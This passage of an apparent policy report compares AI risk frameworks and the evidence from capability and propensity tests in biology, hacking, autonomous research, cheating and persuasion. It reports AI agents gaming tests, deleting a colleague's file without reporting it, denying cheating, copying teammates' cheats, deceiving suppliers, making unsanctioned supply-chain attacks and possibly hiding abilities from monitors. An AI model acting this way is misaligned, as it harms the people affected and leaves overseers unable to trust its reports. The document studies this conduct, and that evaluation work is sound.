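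A numerical limit is easy to understand, but it can miss harm that is spread across many small incidents. If agents broke into 500 companies in unrelated attacks and cost each one $10 million, the total would be $5 billion, but no single incident would come near the $1 billion limit. The EU's definition has no numerical limit, but it leaves companies and regulators to argue over what "significant impact" means. California's list omits manipulation and discrimination.

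New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It covered "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through CBRN weapons or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. An accident that injured 70 people would have met California's threshold but not New York's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

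Both states set their threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A model between the two thresholds can therefore face the EU's obligations on systemic risk without counting as a frontier model in California.

### China's sorting by origin

China's main guidance on AI risks starts from where a risk originates. The document is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 is a technical committee on cybersecurity, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's most influential AI standards body. The framework divides risks into three classes:

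- inherent risks, which come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure;
- application risks, which arise when people use, misuse or abuse AI;
- derivative risks, which are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

The framework's risk classes have changed with the technology. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the first version, in 2024, focused on inherent and application risks. The second, in 2025, added derivative risks such as effects on employment. The third pays more attention to agents and to robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. Wen says the framework isn't mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

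TC260's list is much broader than California's because it starts from the technology's flaws as well as its dangerous uses. It covers false output, biased algorithms, badly labelled training data and emotional dependence on robots. It also includes the danger that other countries will use export controls to cut off chips and software, which is more a risk to China's AI industry than from AI.

The four cases from the start of this comparison show how differently the rules treat the same events.

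| Case | EU Code | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to break into a bank | Cyber offence, if large-scale and sophisticated | Only if the model acts without meaningful oversight and the damage is great enough | Application risk: spread of hacking ability |
| A model breaks into a system unasked | Cyber offence or loss of control | Covered if the damage is great enough | Inherent risk and application risk |
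| A hiring tool marks down women | Not specified; the provider may identify it | Not covered | Inherent risk: algorithmic bias |
| A chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine | Not specified; unreliability is a listed source | Not covered | Inherent risk: false output |

China's framework covers all four cases, but the break-in that nobody asked for fits in two places. TC260 classes models that broke into real systems to improve their test scores as an inherent risk, under behaviour that departs from expectations. It also lists autonomous cyberattacks by agents among the application risks. Both classifications are reasonable, since the model's tendencies and the permissions people gave it each contributed. The single cause codes in the MIT repository create the same difficulty when a case has more than one cause.

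Capability still matters in the Chinese framework, but mostly for deciding how serious a risk is. TC260 recommends grading risks by how intelligent a system is, and where and how widely people use it. A model that helps run a city's hospitals could therefore need stricter measures than a more intelligent one that writes film scripts.

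## Tests and trials in weapons, hacking and autonomous work

Company frameworks and the EU's Code require developers to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. This should be easiest in biology, hacking and autonomous work, because testers can usually check the result, such as whether cells in a dish are alive or whether an attack on a test network reached its target.

### Biology on a screen

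Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI has a similar threshold for models that enable novices to create known biological or chemical threats, with the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. Both thresholds are based on uplift, but neither includes a numerical measure of it.

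The cheapest tests are sets of questions. For instance, experts wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can answer technical questions about laboratory work with viruses. The best models already outperform experts on several tests of this type. But these tests measure only the accuracy of a model's answers, whereas the thresholds concern what a novice could do with the model.

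*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. ("In silico" means on a computer.) On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7% on average and the others scored 5.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. Across all the tests, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.

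### Biology in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran with real equipment. Over eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, which is close to OpenAI's baseline of 2021. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

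The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and experienced forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

One fewer person succeeded with models than without, a difference that means very little. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from models cutting the success rate to about a quarter to more than doubling it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

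The other results suggest a small benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that having a model makes people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

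### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

The upper end of the laboratory estimate is below the threefold improvement on the computer tests, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. One likely reason is that written questions don't test manual skill. A novice has to keep samples sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy, and a video may teach these skills better than text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

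Novices also struggled to get good answers from the models and to notice bad ones. In one task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes an expert might have caught. The novices with models first requested supplies sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so practice doesn't seem to have solved the problem. The novices with models also came to trust them less during the trial, while those without grew more convinced that a model would have helped them.

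The laboratory trial is better evidence about the thresholds, because weapons require laboratory work. But it could overstate the risk, because the researchers simplified some of the tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. It could also understate the risk, because the participants had only four hours of training in using the models, which dated from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

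Whether the models in the trial were below Anthropic's threshold depends on what "significantly" means. The interval extends to 2.62, so for these models and these novices the trial rules out a success rate ten times as high, but not one twice as high.

Developers had to decide on safeguards before the trial's results were available. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in June 2025, the month the trial began, as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology. The results came out the following February. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The results suggest that this may have been premature for the models of 2025. It was still a reasonable choice, because unneeded safeguards mostly inconvenience honest biologists, whereas missing a real danger could kill people.

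### Hacking

A model crosses OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can do either of two things. The first is to produce working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It must do this without human help, for flaws of every severity and across many "hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

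The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability at two levels. In "capture the flag" tasks, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting flaws in a simulated system. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview now succeeds at 73% of them. These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack has many stages, so AISI also built simulated networks called "cyber ranges". In one of them, The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network.

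Small chances of failure add up over a long chain of steps. If the 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one try at each, it would need a 98.4% chance of success at each step to finish the whole attack 60% of the time. In practice a model can often retry a step, but a weakness at any stage can still stop it.

In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. These rates are rough because there were so few attempts, and a standard 95% interval for three successes in ten attempts is about 7% to 65%.

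A success rate of 30% could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since ten attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. They also start with the attacker already inside the network. Completing both ranges therefore does not show that a model can attack the hardened targets in OpenAI's threshold.

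OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a stronger model that it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert opinion, and it had not finished testing the model.

Before it was certain that Astra met the threshold, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training and tests, so that a security team could interrupt dangerous actions. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have left the model under weaker controls until then. It is also hard to prove that a model has this ability, because testers can't test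 it on real power grids.

### Time horizons

Autonomous work is harder to define than a break-in because it can include any long task that a model completes without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* deals with this by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't show how long the model itself works, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

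METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needed an hour and another needed four, the task would count as two hours long. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the same form as the standard model of testing, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty:

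P = σ(a(ln h − ln t)).

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which P is 50%), and a sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If a is 1, the formula simplifies to h / (h + t), and a model with an eight-hour horizon has the following chances.

| Length of task for a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% |
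| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

This model would have an 80% horizon of only two hours, which matters to anyone who needs the work to be reliable.

The curve describes an average over many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR pays also know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for an experienced one.

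Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

The growth rate is more reliable than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then become 12 or 62.

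This is less of a problem for forecasts, such as those the EU's Code requires. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error would shift the predicted date of crossing a threshold by just over four months. The forecast could still be wrong if the pace changed. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI, which also measures time horizons for hacking, had to cut its estimate of their doubling time from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted.

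Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

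It is also unclear how far the horizons apply to work that nobody can score automatically. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

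A time horizon can't determine a decision by itself, because OpenAI's tiers for loss of control include autonomy but don't specify a number of hours. One example in the second tier is a model that "reliably completes complex end-to-end software projects". Someone still has to judge whether a horizon of 27 hours, or of 270, amounts to that ability, because a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable and real projects are messier than METR's tasks.

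### Doubling the pace of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusual because it includes numbers. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Anthropic also considers the threshold met if the rate of AI progress at least doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would, for reasons probably related to automated research.

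In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power to train their models, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. The result is a ninefold "effective scale-up". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

In the example, if automated researchers did nothing to speed up the supply of chips, computing power would still only triple that year. Better algorithms would have to provide the remaining factor of 27, equal to three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

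Anthropic points out that making researchers twice as productive doesn't necessarily double what their research produces. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But the experiment compared two models, rather than a model with no model, and covered only one task with an easily measured result, so it doesn't show that AI research as a whole would go 1.8 times as fast.

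METR also used Anthropic's internal data to study the pace of progress inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusions. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate of the speed-up had a wide interval, from 1.3 to 3 times. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a scale-up of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year.

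Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold. The central estimate supports this view, but the interval includes rates well below a doubling. If Anthropic followed OpenAI's practice with Astra, it would treat the threshold as crossed because it can't rule that out. That would be the safer reading, particularly as Anthropic's wording covers a doubling the company either observes or expects.

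Outsiders can't settle the question from published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, because companies keep stronger ones for their own use.

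Even METR leaves the decision about the threshold to Anthropic. In September, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which it had tested over ten business days before release. METR assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so, but said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in the company's policies.

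### Low scores and high scores

Most of these tests are easier than the real tasks they stand in for. A virology exam requires no manual skill, and nobody defends AISI's ranges. A model that fails a test would very probably fail the real task, but one that passes might fail it too. OpenAI therefore uses some tests only to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. If OpenAI can't rule this out, it looks for more evidence, such as by asking experts to probe the model.

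The following table uses invented numbers to show the difference. It assumes that 20 models out of 100 are dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models with a high score | Harmless models with a high score | Chance that a low scorer is dangerous | Chance that a high scorer is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good test | 19 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 2% | 37% |
| The same test with poor elicitation | 10 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 17% | 24% |
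| A saturated test | 19 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 20% | 20% |

With a good test, only one of the 49 models with low scores is dangerous, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is a reason to worry, but most models with high scores are harmless.

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation gives more of the dangerous models low scores. It would also lower the scores of some harmless models, an effect the table ignores. Elicitation depends partly on how much text a model can read and write during an attempt, measured in tokens (fragments of words). AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt in one set of hacking tests and up to 50 million in another. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without such a cap, models would succeed so often that AISI could no longer calculate reliable time horizons.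 A low score may therefore reflect the token limit. It can also go out of date quickly, since AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview did better than an earlier one with the same name.

A test is saturated when nearly every model does well on it. In the table, a saturated test leaves the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%, whatever the model scores, so running it is pointless. Saturation also makes estimates less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's older tasks, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and for many of those it had only estimates of how long people would take.

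As a test becomes saturated, its results also depend more on how researchers analyse them. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The choice of tasks matters too. After METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Harder tasks help, but preparing them takes skilled people a lot of time, and the models keep catching up.

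Models may also distort their own test results. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control includes models that can recognise a test if prompted and may subtly underperform when told to. Models in the next tier can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of test. If such a model hid an ability, its score would understate that ability, as it would with poor elicitation, but more effort by the testers might not correct the error. A low score is therefore least reassuring for the models that are best at deception. Whether a model would hide an ability depends on its propensities, which are harder to test than its abilities.

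Anthropic warns that by the time models can do most AI research, they may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. It recommends that developers then consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

Cheating can inflate scores. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that finds the hidden text through a forbidden shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for cheating and rescores the affected attempts. Rescoring makes the results more accurate, but the cheating itself may be a warning sign about how a model would behave outside a test.

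### Attackers and defences

These tests help estimate the chance that an attack would succeed, but they don't show who would attempt it. Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers an equipped laboratory and paid them by the hour. A terrorist would have to find premises and buy materials without attracting attention, but might be more determined than a paid student volunteer, or know someone with experience.

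The tests also don't show how often people would attempt attacks. AISI chose to run ten attempts on each range, so that number can't be used to estimate how many criminals would use the same model. Suppose anyone can download a weak model that succeeds in 1% of attacks, and criminals use it 50,000 times, succeeding 500 times. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would do less damage if its developer gave access only to people it had checked and they misused it 100 times, because only 60 attacks would succeed.

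Defences also affect the risk, starting with those around the model. The novices in the laboratory trial used models without the usual filters, so the results show how much the models could help, not how much help a member of the public could get from them. Filters and access controls help only while attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere. In 2025, AISI found that models whose weights anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, and the gap was smaller in later tests.

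AI can also improve the targets' defences. OpenAI wants defenders to use models like Astra to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Their success depends largely on people who play no part in testing AI models, such as the technicians who keep a hospital's computers up to date. A model that finds a thousand flaws could make the hospital safer if the technicians install fixes within days, but it could help attackers break in if the technicians take a year.

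## Why loss of control and manipulation are harder to test

A criminal trying to break into a bank already has a motive, so a test of hacking only needs to measure how much a model would help. With loss of control, the model itself acts against people's wishes, so testers also need to know whether it would choose to do so. Harmful manipulation usually has a person behind it, but the harm depends on how it affects the thinking of thousands of other people. The EU's Code lists both risks alongside weapons and hacking, and providers are expected to assess all four in much the same way.

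### Ability, propensity and opportunity

Loss of control is an outcome, not an ability. Like a burglary, it requires skill, inclination and opportunity together, so a reckless model connected to nothing but a calculator doesn't pose this risk. For agents that do ordinary work, a rough formula is:

expected incidents = T × o × c × s.

Here T is the number of tasks people give the agent, o is the share of tasks that offer a chance to break the rules, c is how often the agent takes that chance, and s is how often it succeeds before anyone stops it. Ability mainly affects s, propensity is c, and affordances determine T and o. In the table below, 0.8% and 62.8% are the lowest and highest cheating rates from a real test of agents. The other inputs are invented.

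| | Cautious agent, little used | Reckless agent, little used | Cautious agent, widely used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (T) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tasks that offer a chance to break the rules (o) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chances the agent takes (c) | 0.8% | 62.8% | 0.8% |
| Attempts that succeed (s) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected incidents | 2 | 157 | 200 |

The cautious agent causes more incidents than the reckless one if people use it a hundred times as much. A capability test would help estimate only s, which is the same in all three columns.

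The formula oversimplifies by treating c and s as independent. An agent may break the rules more often when it expects not to be caught, so better hiding skills could raise both.

A developer who includes loss of control in a list of dangerous capabilities is sorting risks partly by cause, because the category depends on who decides to do the harm.

### How developers word their thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and for subterfuge. Together, these traits must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently".

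The first part of this threshold describes what people do with a model, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one. The last part assumes the propensity instead of measuring it. It also distinguishes deliberate causes, such as a saboteur planting a harmful goal in a model, from inadvertent ones, such as a developer's training going wrong, and that distinction belongs in a cause-based taxonomy.

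Propensity matters when a developer has to argue that such a system is safe. Anthropic expects early arguments to rely heavily on the model's inability to do much harm. Later arguments would probably combine restrictions on access, monitoring, tests of whether the model could commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness is closer to a pure capability threshold. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of its setting, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Because this depends partly on what Google knows, two equally stealthy models could fall on different sides of the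 threshold if Google had studied one more thoroughly.

OpenAI describes three tiers based on autonomy, the ability to deceive, and the potential for unauthorised action. It calls them exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. A model in the second tier can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so", which again leaves open whether it would. In the third tier, the model surpasses the best human experts at most complex projects, and monitors can't reliably tell whether it is evading human control, even if they read its reasoning.

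The third tier is hard to use as a threshold, because a developer can't easily tell when its own observations have stopped being reliable. It helps that OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out. A developer could also train a copy of the model to hide forbidden behaviour and check whether the monitors detect it. That would test the monitors fairly well, but it wouldn't show whether the original model hides anything.

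### Tests of cheating

Researchers usually test propensity by giving a model a task, leaving an improper shortcut open, and counting how often the model takes it. Many of these tests measure reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker compares 20 models in this way. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without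 reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

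The order near the top is uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. But chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

Gray Swan classifies cheating under loss of control, one of its four catastrophic risks, and bias under "general risks". Deleting a colleague's file is much less serious than a catastrophe, but the test is still relevant if small transgressions predict large ones, and there is some evidence that they do. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. But nobody has shown that a model that cheats 0.8% of the time is proportionately less likely to sabotage its developer than one that cheats 8%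 of the time.

### How much the setting matters

A model's propensity can change greatly with its instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited each of the 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The models appeared to pass 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

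The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when stricter prompts listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, but this may be chance. Each model had only 23 attempts per prompt, so one extra cheat would raise its rate by more than four percentage points.

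Pressure has the opposite effect to strict instructions. EconoTimes' *PropensityBench Finds Pressure Raises Harmful AI Tool Choices* describes a benchmark of 5,874 scenarios in which 12 models could choose between harmful and harmless tools. The models chose harmful tools about 19% of the time without added pressure, and about 47% of the time when they faced deadlines, financial risk or threats to their autonomy. They also chose harmful tools more often when those tools had harmless-sounding names.

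Whether an agent cheats can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although such agents rarely did so when working alone. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

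In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The formula for expected incidents doesn't account for this because it treats each agent's decision as independent. A company that tested one agent at a time and found almost no cheating could still have a serious problem when hundreds of them worked together.

Asking a model what it did can't replace checking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Recent models are also becoming harder to oversee in general.

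Rare behaviour is harder still to rule out. If an agent never misbehaves in 300 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar situations would produce about 10,000 incidents. This might be tolerable for file deletions, but a single successful act of sabotage might be enough to cause the catastrophe Anthropic describes. More runs without misbehaviour would lower the upper limit, but only for situations like those tested, and only if the model behaves the same way whether or not a situation looks like a test.

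### Does propensity follow capability?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are more inclined to break rules, so a capability test may not work even as a rough test of propensity. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating may become a larger threat to tests if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat, but this warning is about their ability to cheat rather than their inclination.

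One result supports a link. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) compares three OpenAI models told only to complete a hacking test. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on, more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Another language model simulated the whole environment, so nothing real was harmed, and the institute turned off the filters that would normally block such actions. The results therefore show what the model attempts rather than what would get through in ordinary use. They can't be dismissed as a quirk of simulation, though, because agents have taken unauthorised actions online in a British test, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

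Gray Swan's results suggest the opposite. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model that worried the institute, had the lowest cheating rate of all 20 models. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. OpenAI may have improved its training between the two versions of Astra, or the two tests may measure different tendencies.

There is good reason to think that tendencies differ. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulation, each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, trying to earn as much as possible. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. All three deceived their suppliers, even though Opus and Grok scored far apart on Gray Swan's test, at 4.1% and 50.9%. Opus made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods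 it had not paid for, and Grok concealed duplicate shipments.

Propensity seems to depend at least as much on how a developer trains the model and where people use it as on how capable the model is. Testers therefore have to measure it separately from capability, in several settings, and again whenever the developer changes the training. A better-trained model may well be both more capable and less inclined to cheat, but a low rate of cheating on one test is weak evidence that the rate will be low on another.

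### Persuasion experiments

Manipulation is hard to test for a different reason. Testers need people to find out whether a model can change someone's mind, whereas they can run a hacking test without any.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated how far they agreed with political statements on a 100-point scale, then talked to one of 19 models instructed to argue for one side of one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants then rated the statements again. The effect is the difference between their average rating after the conversation and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

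The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3. Some changes had a large effect on how persuasive a model was, while others had almost none.

| Change | Added shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Talking to GPT-4o instead of reading a 200-word message by it | 2.9 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
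| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size | 3.5 points |
| Choosing among possible replies for persuasiveness (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |

Personal information has a surprisingly small effect, given how many people worry about tailored propaganda. Other researchers have found larger effects from tailoring messages to a person's psychological profile, so the question is still open.

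A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points.

Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, more persuasive by having it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and using a second model to pick the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. Llama's training took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-4o and less than a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. ALLAI's concern that the threshold could miss a model adapted for manipulation therefore seems justified.

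### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion can do good, as when a doctor convinces a patient to stop smoking by explaining the evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

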